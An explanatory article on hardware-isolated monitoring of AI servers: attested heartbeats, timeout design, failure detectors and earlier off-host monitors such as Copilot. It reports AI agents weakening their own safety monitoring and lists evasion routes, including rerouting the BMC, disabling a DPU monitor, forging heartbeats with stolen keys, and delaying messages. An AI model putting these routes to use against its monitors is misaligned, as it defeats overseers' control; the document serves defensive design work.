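# Hardware-isolated monitoring of AI systems: trusted controllers, attested heartbeats and timeouts

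## What a hardware-isolated monitor is and what it must prove

Hardware-isolated monitoring supervises an AI system from a computer that the AI system's own machine cannot control. An AI model runs on a server, partly on the host (the main processor and its operating system) but mostly on accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs). The monitor is a program that watches this workload and reports or acts on what it finds. It runs on a trusted controller, a separate processor with its own memory and firmware (the low-level software stored in a device) that the host cannot reach. At regular intervals, the controller sends a short signed message, called a heartbeat, to a receiver outside the server. Heartbeats give the receiver evidence that the monitor is running, and if they stop, the receiver has to decide how to interpret their absence.

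A monitor is easier to install on the host itself, where it can read whatever the operating system can read. But software with full control of the host also controls the monitor. It can stop the monitor, change its code or settings so that it keeps running but reports nothing, or feed it false data, such as a list of running jobs with one missing. Signing the reports does not help much, because an ordinary program on the host keeps its signing key in memory that such software can read.

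### Three adversaries

In the familiar case of outside malware, an attacker breaks in over the network and takes full control of the host, including its drivers and boot files, but normally has nobody on site. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, describes malware that prevents a device from rebooting so that no update can remove it. An attacker can use such malware to hold a whole fleet of devices for ransom.

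An operator who wants to evade a rule is harder to deal with, because the operator owns the servers and can open them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a separate "Guarantee Processor" inside a secure enclosure, so that AI developers can make credible promises about how they use their accelerators. If the operator wants to cheat in secret, it is enough that tampering leaves traces, but for an operator who would break a commitment openly, the paper calls for an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before anyone can bypass the check.

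The party doing the checking must also trust the device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to build that trust, including supply chains that the checking side trusts and random inspection of tamper-evident enclosures. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if states think subversion is likely enough, mutual verification may fail even if no one has cheated, and that the last resort is to power off the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm they are off. This forfeits everything the chips would have earned.

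The remaining adversary is an AI agent acting on the infrastructure it runs on. Staff may already have given it administrator rights for its work, so it may not need to break in. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two incidents in which its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, assume throughout that the attacker is a deployed model. Because a model might talk a technician into altering the hardware for it, they want people to inspect the hardware periodically for damage and unauthorised parts.

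### The parts of an AI server

The DGX B300, an eight-accelerator server from the chip maker NVIDIA, contains all the parts that matter here.

| Part | What it does | In the DGX B300 | Can the host write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Runs the operating system and directs the AI workload | 2 Intel Xeon processors, 2 TB of memory | Yes |
| Accelerators | Do most of the model's computation | 8 GPUs with 288 GB of memory each | Yes: it loads their programs and data |
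| Network cards | Connect the accelerators to other servers | 8 ConnectX-8 cards | Yes, through their drivers |
| Data processing unit (DPU) | A network card with its own processors and operating system | 2 BlueField-3 DPUs | Yes in the default mode; a restricted mode can shut it out |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | A small computer for administering the server remotely | 1, on a replaceable module with its own network port | In part, including its network settings |
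| Power and reset lines | Switch components on and off or restart them | 12 power supplies | In part: it can restart itself, but the BMC can also cut its power |

The BMC seems a natural place to run a monitor. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) says BMCs operate separately from the operating system, even when the system is shut down. A DGX B300 server will not boot with fewer than three working power supplies, but its BMC remains available. The BMC reads temperatures, voltages and fan speeds, identifies the GPUs, and can turn the server off or force a hard reset.

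Although a BMC is separate from the host, an administrator on the host's command line can change the BMC's network address, as NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* explains. An intruder with the same rights could therefore cut the BMC off from whoever is waiting for its messages, without altering the monitor's code. In *Connecting to DGX B300*, NVIDIA recommends putting the BMC port on an isolated management network. This helps against attackers elsewhere on the network, but it does not block access from the host.

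Whether a monitor on a DPU is isolated from the host depends on how the DPU is configured, so two servers with identical parts can differ. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes a default mode in which the host is trusted. Unless somebody has locked the option, a host administrator can switch the device to behave as a plain network card. After the next reset, a BlueField-3's own processors are inactive, and so is any monitor running on them. In the restricted "zero-trust" mode, the host cannot make that change, and the data centre's administrator can also block it from writing new firmware to the card. A stuck DPU may still depend on the host to recover, because NVIDIA permits a hard reset of a BlueField only when every connected host asserts a particular reset signal.

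Another option replaces the separate controller with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a shared chip that the hardware shields from the operating system and other software. Petrie and Aarne consider software on the host, attested by a TEE, the most straightforward route for a third party. The TEE would protect the monitor's code and keys from most attacks by an intruder, but it would not keep the monitor running. TEEs on processors and GPUs protect the confidentiality and integrity of data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) says they do not guarantee availability, because whoever controls the host can deny service at will. A distant party could still notice that the monitor had stopped reporting, but the monitor could not be relied on to cut the power, because the host could stop it first.

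### Measurement, signature and attestation

A distant party cannot look inside the controller, so it needs evidence of what the controller is running. That evidence begins with a hash, a short number computed from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the number, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that gives the same number. Measuring a program means computing its hash before starting it.

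The root of trust is the small piece of hardware or firmware that takes the first measurement. Nothing earlier can check it, so everybody has to assume it is correct. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device that starts from code in read-only memory. This code measures the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system before starting it. Each stage must be unable to alter the record that an earlier stage made about it, or malicious code could falsify the record of itself.

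The device then signs the record with a private key that stays inside the hardware, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), the manufacturer also issues a certificate vouching for the device's key. The signed statement of what a device is running is called an attestation, and the party outside the server that checks it is called the verifier. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for attestation on accelerators themselves, so that a remote party can check their boot measurements without trusting the host.

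One gap remains. An intruder could record a genuine attestation on Monday, replace the software on Tuesday and send Monday's message again. To prevent this the verifier first sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses once. Write *m* for the measurement and *n* for the nonce. The device returns

*m*, *n*, and *s* = Sign(*m*, *n*),

where Sign uses its private key. The verifier accepts the reply only if *s* checks out against the public key, *n* is the number it has just sent, and *m* is on its list of approved measurements. Since nobody could have signed *n* before knowing it, the device must have made the reply after the question. Engineers call this property freshness.

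An attestation based on a boot measurement identifies the program that started. It doesn't show whether an attacker has since exploited a bug in that program, because the boot measurement stays the same. A matching measurement also doesn't establish that the program is good. Birkholz and colleagues write of verifying that a system is in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, says a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit of the code. The group also insists that the verifier be able to grant or withhold something. Attestations that end up in a log nobody reads have no effect on security.

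### Acting on silence

The oldest device for responding to a missing signal is the watchdog timer, a hardware countdown that resets a machine unless something restarts the count in time. Birkholz and colleagues apply it to malware that holds a device for ransom. A watchdog in a protected part of the device forces a reboot unless it keeps receiving fresh attestation results about the system's health. Because the malware cannot produce these results, the watchdog reboots the device even if the malware blocks a normal reboot.

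A remote verifier must also set a timeout window, which is how long it will go without hearing from the monitor, and a rule for what happens when the window runs out. A fail-closed system stops the workload, while a fail-open system lets it continue, perhaps with an alarm to the staff. *Guillotine* is designed to fail closed. If the supervising software fails one of its own internal checks, it reboots into an offline state.

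A fail-closed system, which stops work when its monitor goes silent, is the obvious choice against an adversary who wants to run unwatched. But it also lets anyone who can silence the monitor disrupt the work, and accidental stops cost money. The Trusted Computing Group notes that the largest AI machines need nearly every component working, so a false alarm in a few places can leave the whole computer idle. A fail-open system avoids those losses by letting work continue, but an adversary who silences the monitor then gains time to work unobserved.

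### Four separate claims

People who say that a monitor "works" may mean any of four things, and the evidence for each is different.

**The monitor is isolated.** The host cannot read or change the controller's memory, firmware or keys. This depends on wiring, settings and the absence of exploitable bugs. Mickens and colleagues would build the isolation into the chip by giving the supervising software its own processor cores and memory, with no electrical path from the model's cores to that memory. Existing management hardware provides weaker isolation, and its firmware has a history of flaws. NVIDIA's own security researchers found 18 in a single review.

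**The monitor is running.** Heartbeats bear directly on this claim, but a valid, fresh heartbeat shows only that something used a particular key recently. To conclude that the monitor is running, the verifier needs an attestation that ties the key to the monitor's measured code. It also needs the isolation claim, because an intruder who has stolen the key can send valid heartbeats from anywhere. Finally, the program must send heartbeats only while its monitoring is making progress. Otherwise the part that signs messages can keep running after the part that inspects the workload has hung.

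**The monitor receives true data.** A controller that the host cannot tamper with may still depend on the host for data about the workload. The BMC's own sensors measure the machine's temperature, which is little help in identifying the model it is training. Petrie and Aarne consider a device that reads accelerator memory directly over the server's internal connections, but they warn that a sophisticated actor may be able to fake the readings in transit. They also note that confidential computing, which uses TEEs to protect data from the host while a chip processes it, currently blocks the device's access as well.

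**The monitor's judgment is good.** Given true data, it recognises the behaviour it is meant to catch without constantly raising false alarms. Hardware cannot prove this. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector of misbehaviour as a black box. Their system supplies it with observations and carries out its verdicts, but does not address the quality of those verdicts. That is a reasonable division of labour, but a poor detector gives poor monitoring even when it is perfectly isolated, and its heartbeats look the same as a good detector's.

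### A fleet of 1,000 servers

An example helps distinguish the claims. A company runs 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each, 8,000 in all. Each server has one trusted controller, which runs the monitor and could be a BMC, a DPU or a purpose-built chip. The verifier is in another building, on machines that the company's AI workloads cannot reach.

When a server joins the fleet, the verifier sends its controller a nonce, checks the returned attestation, and records the approved monitor's public key. From then on, the controller sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, signed with the matching private key and with proof that it is recent. The verifier receives an average of 100 heartbeats a second, or 8.64 million a day.

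Suppose one server's heartbeats stop. The malware may have disabled the controller, the operator may have pulled a cable, or an agent may have changed a network setting while doing another job. The monitor may also have crashed, or a busy switch may have dropped a message. The verifier receives no heartbeat in any of these cases, so it can't distinguish between them. If the network loses one heartbeat in a million, about nine go missing each day, and a fail-closed verifier that tolerated no gap would stop a healthy server each time.

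## Timeouts for honest failures: watchdogs and failure detectors, 1985 to 2004

For decades, engineers who studied unresponsive machines assumed that machines stop or slow down by accident, not through sabotage, and that networks drop messages at random. Every limit they found also applies to a verifier that faces an adversary, and their calculations are still the way to choose a timeout window.

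### Watchdog timers

*Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* (In Compliance Magazine) describes the simplest watchdog timer as a countdown that the program restarts by sending a pulse over a single pin. Designers usually set the timeout to the length of the longest uninterrupted task plus a margin. The timer catches a program that has hung, for instance in an endless loop.

A program can also fail while still sending pulses. Analog Devices' *Why would a customer require a windowed watchdog part* gives the example of a processor stuck in a loop that sends pulses continuously at its clock frequency. A plain watchdog would never time out. A windowed watchdog sets both an earliest and a latest permitted time for each pulse, so it treats a pulse that arrives too early as a fault.

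Correct timing still doesn't show that the program did the right work. To check this, each routine can write its own marker into a list, and the program can send the pulse only if the markers are complete and in order. A question-and-answer watchdog tests whether the processor can still calculate. Texas Instruments (2024) describes a chip with this kind of watchdog. The processor reads a number called the question, computes a four-byte answer from it and writes the bytes back in a fixed order. The first three bytes are due in the first half of the window and the last in the second half. Texas Instruments' *Watchdog Sequence Events and Status Updates* lists separate error flags for early answers, sequence errors and timeouts, so engineers can later see how the processor failed.

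| Watchdog | What restarts the count | Fault it adds to the list | Fault it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A pulse before the deadline | A program that has hung | A runaway loop that keeps sending pulses |
| Windowed | A pulse neither too early nor too late | Tasks that finish too fast | Wrong work done on time |
| Question-and-answer | A correct answer, in order and on time | Skipped steps and faulty arithmetic | Software that answers correctly but does harm |

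IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, limits how much fault coverage a designer may claim for each monitoring method. According to Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits*, the limit is low for a plain watchdog, medium for a windowed one, and high for a combination of timing and sequence checks. Designers who use an arrangement outside the standard have to prove their claim by deliberately introducing faults and counting how many the watchdog catches.

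All of these ratings assume that the watchdog has its own clock. If it shares an oscillator with the processor, a broken oscillator stops both the program and the countdown that should have caught the failure. *In Compliance Magazine* adds that the watchdog often needs a reliable power supply and a location outside the processor chip. The argument for putting an AI monitor on a trusted controller is much the same, except that the shared failure would come from an intruder rather than a broken oscillator.

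None of these watchdogs defends against an intruder. The question-and-answer chip that Analog Devices describes draws its questions from an eight-bit register with 255 possible values, and the company publishes the formula for the answers. A malfunctioning processor will probably answer incorrectly, but malware can compute the answers as easily as legitimate software can. Authenticated watchdog timers, which came later, accept only messages signed by a remote party.

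### Why a slow machine looks dead

A watchdog sits on the same circuit board as its processor, so a pulse arrives almost at once. A verifier in another building has to allow for network delays, so working out whether a missing pulse means a failure or a late message becomes a mathematical problem.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of running programs, called processes, will agree on a value, 0 or 1, by exchanging messages if even one process may stop without notice. The proof assumes that the network delivers every message exactly once, but with no limit on how long delivery takes or how slowly a process may run. It also assumes that the processes have no synchronised clocks.

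In the proof, the group's state is bivalent if both outcomes are still possible. Some starting state must be bivalent, because otherwise two starting states, one bound to end in 0 and the other in 1, would differ only in the input of a single process. If that process never takes a step, the others have the same information in both cases, yet they would have to reach different decisions.

The rest of the proof shows that, under any procedure, an unlucky order of deliveries can keep the group bivalent for ever. To stop being bivalent, the group would have to reach a point where the outcome depends on which message one particular process handles first. The other processes must be able to finish without hearing from that process, because it may be dead. But it may only be slow, and it may already have taken steps that commit the group to the opposite value.

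A verifier waiting for heartbeats has a simpler task because it doesn't need anyone's agreement, but it faces the same obstacle. Suppose it declares a controller dead after *W* seconds of silence. The controller may have died, or it may be healthy while the network holds its messages for *W* + 1 seconds. The verifier has received the same messages in either case, so it can't tell which has happened. Any finite *W* can therefore lead it to declare a healthy controller dead, but if it waits forever, it will never detect a real failure.

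A guaranteed limit on delay removes the ambiguity. If every heartbeat leaves on time and arrives within two seconds, a heartbeat that is three seconds late proves a failure. Real networks seldom offer such a guarantee, so a timeout rests on an assumption about delay that may be false. Fischer and colleagues concluded from their theorem that the field needed more realistic assumptions about timing and less stringent requirements, not that practical solutions were impossible.

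Slowdowns are common in AI clusters today. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU training cluster, found that operators had repeatedly excluded some servers because they had slowed down, not stopped. Training synchronises the machines at every step, so one slow server can delay them all. Slowdowns are harder to detect than stops because they may not produce an error code. The study cites earlier work in which 59% of training jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs were affected by slow components, with an average delay of about 35%.

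### Completeness and accuracy

Since no detector can be both certain and prompt on such a network, Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, asked how much error a system can tolerate. Their failure detector is a component that keeps a list of processes it suspects have crashed. It may add a healthy process by mistake and remove it later.

They judged such detectors by two properties. The first is **completeness**. For each crashed process, strong completeness requires every working process to suspect it permanently from some point on, while weak completeness requires at least one working process to do so. A detector that always suspects every process is perfectly complete but useless, so the second property limits false suspicions.

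This second property is **accuracy**, which comes in four grades:

- *Strong accuracy:* no process comes under suspicion before it crashes.
- *Weak accuracy:* at least one working process never comes under suspicion.
- *Eventual strong accuracy:* after some point in time, no working process comes under suspicion.
- *Eventual weak accuracy:* after some point in time, at least one working process is free of suspicion for good.

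Two levels of completeness and four of accuracy give eight classes of detector. These reduce to four because processes can turn weak completeness into strong completeness by sending one another their lists of suspects. The "eventually perfect" class, written ◇P, matters in practice and combines strong completeness with eventual strong accuracy.

Chandra and Toueg also outlined how to approximate such a detector with timeouts. Each process regularly announces that it is alive. If a receiver times out on a process and later hears from it, the receiver removes that process from its list of suspects and lengthens its timeout. On many real networks, the timeout eventually becomes long enough that these mistakes stop, at least for a while. This is adequate for accidental failures, but someone who can delay messages on purpose could exploit the same rule to lengthen the timeout.

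These detectors were meant for algorithms that tolerate mistakes. If the detector keeps malfunctioning, Chandra and Toueg's agreement algorithms may never reach a decision, but they do not reach conflicting ones. A fail-closed verifier lacks this protection because it acts on suspicion alone. It is closer to Isis, an earlier system that Chandra and Toueg describe in a footnote. Isis forced healthy processes to crash when it wrongly suspected them, so its detector appeared to applications never to make a mistake.

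Without such enforcement, suspecting a machine of failure has no effect on that machine. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, waits 40 seconds before declaring a server unreachable and, by default, another 300 seconds before evicting its work. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) notes that a server that has only lost its connection keeps running that work for up to 340 seconds. In the fleet of 1,000 servers, an AI workload could likewise keep running after the verifier had stopped waiting to hear from the workload's monitor, unless something at the server could stop it.

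### How fast and how often wrong

Completeness and accuracy say what happens eventually, which is not much help to an operator with a deadline. A detector that notices a crash an hour late still counts as complete. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, replaced "eventually" with three quantities that an engineer can measure:

- **Detection time** runs from a crash to the moment when permanent suspicion begins.
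- **Mistake recurrence time** runs from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next.
- **Mistake duration** runs from the start of a false suspicion to its correction.

One measure that follows from these is the probability that the detector's output is right at a random moment, but it doesn't show how often the detector makes mistakes. A detector that alternates between 12 seconds of trust and 4 seconds of false suspicion is right 75% of the time. One that alternates between 3 seconds and 1 second is also right 75% of the time, but it makes four times as many mistakes. If every mistake stops a training run, the operator will care far more about the number of mistakes than about the percentage.

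Chen and colleagues also found a flaw in the common practice of restarting the timeout whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the last heartbeat before a crash is delayed, the countdown starts late. The worst-case detection time is therefore the timeout plus the maximum network delay, which may be far longer than the average delay.

Their solution sets each deadline relative to the time when a heartbeat is due to be sent. The sender sends heartbeat *i* at time σᵢ, with an interval η between heartbeats, and the receiver allows each one a delay of δ. At time τᵢ = σᵢ + δ, the receiver checks whether heartbeat *i* or any later one has arrived. If none has, it begins to suspect that the sender has failed.

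The limit on detection time follows in a few steps. Suppose the controller dies after sending heartbeat *i* − 1 and before sending heartbeat *i*. Neither heartbeat *i* nor any later one will ever exist, so the receiver must be suspicious from time σᵢ + δ at the latest. The controller was still alive when it sent heartbeat *i* − 1, at σᵢ − η. The detection time therefore cannot exceed

(σᵢ + δ) − (σᵢ − η) = δ + η.

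The limit on detection time doesn't depend on network delay, so a slow network causes more false alarms but can't postpone the detection of a real crash. Chen and colleagues proved that, among all detectors with the same heartbeat rate and the same limit on detection time, theirs is the most likely to be right at a random moment. The basic version needs synchronised clocks. Another version instead estimates when each heartbeat should arrive from the arrival times of recent ones.

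### A timeout window for 1,000 servers

In the example fleet, the heartbeat interval η is 10 seconds. With δ set to 15 seconds, the timeout window is 25 seconds, or 2.5 intervals. We assume that the network loses one heartbeat in 1,000, that losses are independent, and that the remaining heartbeats arrive within a fraction of a second.

When the verifier checks for heartbeat *i*, 15 seconds after it was due to be sent, heartbeat *i* + 1 has also had 5 seconds to arrive. A false alarm therefore requires the loss of two heartbeats in a row, which has a probability of one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). At 8.64 million heartbeats a day, that means about 8.6 false alarms a day on average. Each lasts about 5 seconds, because the next heartbeat normally arrives 30 seconds after the last good one.

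Raising δ to 25 seconds extends the window to 35 seconds, or 3.5 intervals. A false alarm now requires three losses in a row, which has a probability of one in a billion. The expected number of false alarms across the fleet falls to 0.00864 a day, or about one every 116 days. But a controller that dies just after sending a heartbeat goes unnoticed for 35 seconds instead of 25.

Lengthening the timeout by ten seconds thus makes false alarms a thousand times rarer. The tradeoff looks excellent for a fail-closed system, where 8.6 false alarms a day would mean 8.6 needless stops, each idling eight accelerators. An operator could also issue a warning after the shorter timeout and stop work only after the longer one.

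Chen and colleagues show how to work backwards from requirements to settings. In their example, the detector must report a crash within 30 seconds and make at most one mistake a month, on a network that loses 1% of messages and delays the rest by 0.02 seconds on average. The procedure gives η = 9.97 seconds and δ = 20.03 seconds. The interval is just under 10 seconds so that a third heartbeat has 0.09 seconds to arrive before the check, which is usually enough. The limit of one mistake a month applies to a single machine, so a fleet of 1,000 servers that only just met it would have about 33 false alarms a day.

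### Suspicion on a scale

A fixed timeout gives a yes-or-no answer and suits only the network it was chosen for. In *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004) proposed a detector that instead outputs a number, phi (φ), which rises the longer no heartbeat arrives. Each application decides at what level of φ to act.

The detector records the gaps between recent heartbeats and estimates from them the probability that the next heartbeat will arrive even later than the present moment. If *t* is the time since the last heartbeat, then

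φ = −log₁₀ P(the gap is longer than *t*).

A φ of 1 means that one gap in 10 is longer than the current silence, a φ of 2 means one in 100, and a φ of 3 means one in 1,000. Hayashibara and colleagues assume that the gaps follow a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the recent sample.

Suppose one server's gaps average 10 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second. After 13 seconds, the silence is three standard deviations longer than average. The probability of a longer gap is about 0.00135, so φ is about 2.9. At 12 seconds φ is 1.6, and at 15 seconds it is 6.5. On a more erratic network, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, 13 seconds of silence would give a φ of 0.8.

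The scale makes graded responses easy. Hayashibara and colleagues describe a coordinator that hands out jobs to worker machines. When φ for a silent worker passes a low threshold, the coordinator stops sending it new jobs. At a moderate threshold it reassigns the unfinished jobs, and at a high one it drops the worker from its list. A verifier could similarly alert staff at one level of φ and stop the workload at a much higher one.

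Thresholds that seem cautious for one machine can be far too low for a fleet. At a threshold of 3, one ordinary gap in 1,000 sets off an alarm, which comes to about 8,600 alarms a day across 1,000 servers. If one heartbeat in 1,000 were lost, the losses would add about as many again. A single loss leaves a gap of 20 seconds. The bell curve describes small variations in delay reasonably well but doesn't account for lost messages, so it gives this gap a φ of about 23, which would make it almost impossible. At that loss rate the gap occurs about once in 1,000, so φ should be about 3.

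In a week-long test between Switzerland and Japan, the φ detector performed about as well as Chen and colleagues' detector. It did slightly better when set for fast detection and slightly worse when set cautiously. Its main advantage is flexibility, which not every user needs. Akka, a toolkit for building distributed software, includes the φ detector with a configurable threshold. In a 2013 discussion titled *Replace the PhiAccrualDetector with a simple timeout detector*, an Akka developer observed that in practice users mostly tuned the acceptable pause between heartbeats, which is close to choosing an ordinary timeout.

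Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, compared 13 failure detectors on PlanetLab, a research network, and found that none was best everywhere. When they allowed half a second or more for detection, a design that keeps both a short and a long history of delays performed best most often. With stricter limits, the best choice depended on the conditions and on which kind of error mattered most. An operator would do better to test candidates on recordings from the fleet's own network than to trust a published ranking.

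### When losses come together

The figures of 8.6 false alarms a day and one in 116 days depend on the assumption that each loss is independent. Multiplying 1/1,000 by itself is valid only if losing one heartbeat doesn't change the chance of losing the next. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that losses are independent only when heartbeats are far enough apart, and that how far depends on the system.

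The assumption that heartbeats are lost independently failed badly in the test between Switzerland and Japan. The sender produced 5,845,712 heartbeats, about ten a second, and 5,822,521 of them arrived, a loss of 0.4%. If the losses had been independent, even one run of three would have been unlikely in the whole week. The 23,191 missing heartbeats actually fell into 814 bursts, 48 of which were longer than 25 heartbeats. The longest burst was 1,093 heartbeats, so the receiver went almost two minutes without one.

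Most of those bursts would have fallen between heartbeats sent 10 seconds apart. But the five longest lasted between 51 and 113 seconds, and each would have set off a false alarm even with the 35-second window. If losses were independent, a loss rate of 0.4% would cause one such alarm in about five years on a single link, but this link would have had at least five in a week. A network inside a data centre should be much more reliable than an intercontinental connection in 2004. Its switches still restart and its cables still fail, though, and these faults drop several messages in a row.

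Sotoma and Madeira (2003), in *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts*, corrected the calculation with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next event depends on the current state. Here the state is the number of heartbeats lost in a row so far. The limit on detection time is still δ + η, because it does not depend on the network. The rate of mistakes changes, and in their simulations the new model did better than the original when losses came in bursts.

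Even slight clustering of losses has a large effect on the fleet. Suppose the overall loss rate is still one heartbeat in 1,000, but after one loss the next heartbeat has a one-in-ten chance of being lost too.

| Timeout window | Losses in a row that cause a false alarm | False alarms if losses are independent | False alarms if losses cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1 | About 8,600 a day | About 7,800 a day |
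| 25 seconds | 2 | About 8.6 a day | About 780 a day |
| 35 seconds | 3 | One in 116 days | About 78 a day |

When losses cluster, the extra 10 seconds reduce false alarms tenfold instead of a thousandfold. An operator who measured only the average loss rate would expect one false alarm every four months but get 78 a day. The verifier should record how long bursts last as well as how many heartbeats go missing, and the window should be longer than the network's routine interruptions.

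Heartbeats from many servers can also be lost at once. If 40 servers share a switch that takes a minute to restart, heartbeats from all 40 are interrupted, and a fail-closed verifier stops 320 working accelerators. If the verifier's own connection fails, all 1,000 servers seem to fail together. A longer window helps only if it outlasts the interruption. Otherwise, the heartbeats need a second route that avoids the switch, or the verifier needs a rule for handling many simultaneous losses, which is safe only while nobody can cause those losses deliberately.

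## Monitors moved off the main processor, 2004 to 2014

A watchdog timer shows whether a program still responds, but an intruder who controls the machine can keep it responding. Starting in 2004, researchers put the monitor on a separate processor that could read the host's memory without the host's help. An intruder then could not easily switch off the monitor, so researchers looking for weaknesses focused on what it could observe.

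These monitors were mostly meant to find rootkits, which are sets of programs that an intruder with administrator rights installs to stay hidden. The most capable rootkits alter the kernel, the core of the operating system, which supplies every other program with information about files, running processes and network connections. Security software on the host relies on that information, so when the kernel supplies false information, the software reports it as true.

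### Copilot: reading memory from a card

*Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) put its monitor on an expansion card with its own processor, which plugged into a desktop PC's PCI bus. The card copied parts of the kernel using direct memory access (DMA), which network and disk cards on that bus already used to read and write memory without involving the main processor.

While the kernel was believed to be clean, the card computed hashes of the kernel's instructions, the instructions of any loaded modules (drivers and other code that the kernel adds while running), and the system call table. This table holds the addresses of the routines that the kernel runs when a program asks it to open a file or start a process. Nearly all the rootkits in the test overwrote entries in it, so that the kernel ran the intruder's routines instead. Every 30 seconds the card hashed the same regions again.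 If a hash had changed, the card reported this over its own cable to a laptop, where a person decided whether an administrator or an intruder had made the change.

Copilot detected all 12 rootkits within 30 seconds of installation. It could also catch new ones because it checked for any change rather than for traces of known rootkits. On a web server with 90 simulated clients, scanning every 30 seconds reduced throughput by 0.84%, every 15 seconds by 1.59%, and every 5 seconds by 3.8%. Continuous scanning reduced it by 13.5%, probably because the card competed with the processor and the network card for access to memory.

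Even this card was isolated only if it was configured correctly. In one mode it loaded its starting software from the host, but in standalone mode it could refuse all the host's attempts to configure it. It still drew power from the host's bus, and an intruder might stop it by shutting the machine down or repeatedly resetting the bus. The laptop therefore polled the card and alerted an administrator if no report came within a set time. Petroni and colleagues also considered sending encrypted reports through the host, which would have allowed a cheaper card. They decided against it, partly because an intruder could block the reports, leaving their absence as the only sign of trouble.

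Suppose the controllers in the fleet of 1,000 servers worked like Copilot, scanning every 30 seconds and sending a heartbeat every 10. If an intruder installed a rootkit just after a scan, the verifier would receive about three valid heartbeats, all reporting on that earlier scan, before the next scan could find anything. It might not learn of the rootkit for 40 seconds, even though it would notice a dead controller within 25.

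Copilot's designers acknowledged that it had gaps. If the kernel was already compromised when the card computed its first hashes, the card would record the rootkit as normal. The card also could not guarantee that malicious code had never run, because it could not pause the processor or read its registers, which hold the values the processor is working on. Hashing did not work for data that changes constantly, such as the list of running processes, because there is no single correct value to compare against.

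In 2006 Petroni, Fraser and colleagues reported that rootkit writers had already begun to alter such data. But most rootkits still made changes that a periodic check could find. Petroni and Hicks examined 25 Linux rootkits in *Automated Detection of Persistent Kernel Control-Flow Attacks* (2007) and found that 24 made lasting changes to the paths the kernel follows through its code.

### Intel's agent presence

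Intel made more modest use of a small separate processor, the Management Engine, which runs its Active Management Technology (AMT). AMT lets administrators monitor a PC's hardware and switch the machine on or off remotely, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel(R) Active Management Technology (Intel AMT)* explains. Intel's *Agent Presence* describes an AMT feature that checks for security programs on the host, such as antivirus software and firewalls.

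Each of these programs, or agents, has a timer in the Management Engine and restarts it by checking in at a set interval. According to Intel's description of its Core vPro processors, if the timer runs out, the Management Engine treats the agent as removed, disabled or tampered with. It records the event and can alert the IT department. Intel kept the check inside the PC to limit network traffic. Heartbeats from every healthy machine could saturate a company's network, so IT departments often polled their PCs only once or twice a day.

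With agent presence, a PC only has to send a message over the network when something is wrong. The IT department therefore cannot tell a healthy PC from one whose alerts cannot get out, because it receives nothing from either. The verifier in the example fleet avoids this ambiguity by requiring regular messages from every server.

Intel's *Agent Presence Attribute* lists five states for an agent: not started, running, expired, stopped and suspended. An agent is expired if it misses its deadline and stopped if it shuts down in an orderly way. The Management Engine can send an alert. According to a reply to the user Amit on Intel's support forum, it can also change the PC's network filters under a preset policy, which could cut the machine off from the network. A later version can also reboot the PC when an agent expires, according to Intel's *Getting Started with Active Management Technology*.

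The weakness is that, although the Management Engine is separate from the host, the agent and the driver that carries its heartbeats both run on the host. An intruder who controls the kernel can stop the antivirus program and run a few lines of code that send heartbeats on schedule. If the heartbeats are unsigned, the Management Engine cannot tell the substitute from the original. A signing key kept on the host would add little, since the intruder could copy it. The intruder could also leave the agent running, still sending genuine heartbeats, and hide the malicious files from it.

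Agent presence is still useful against software that crashes, employees who uninstall their antivirus program, and malware that kills the program without imitating it, all of which are common problems in an office. But the monitor in this arrangement is the antivirus program, which is still on the host, and only its watchdog has moved.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine*, used the Management Engine to check the host's integrity, much as Copilot had done from a card.

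### The 2007 memory-view attack

Copilot's hashes were reliable only if the card and the main processor read the same memory. Rutkowska (2007), in *Beyond The CPU*, demonstrated at the Black Hat security conference that they might not. On the AMD computers she studied, requests from a card and from the processor reach memory by different routes, and software with full control of the host can change the settings that direct the card's requests.

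In her demonstrations, either the machine crashed when the card tried to read a protected region, or the card received meaningless filler while the processor continued to use the real contents. Rutkowska also discussed ways to give the card convincing false contents, though she said some needed more research.

Filler hides malicious code from an investigator who copies memory after a break-in. Copilot would have been less vulnerable to it, because filler in place of the kernel would have produced the wrong hash and set off an alarm. False contents that included a clean copy of the kernel would have been far worse, because they would have produced the right hash. Rutkowska named Copilot as an example of the devices she had in mind, although it was not generally available at the time.

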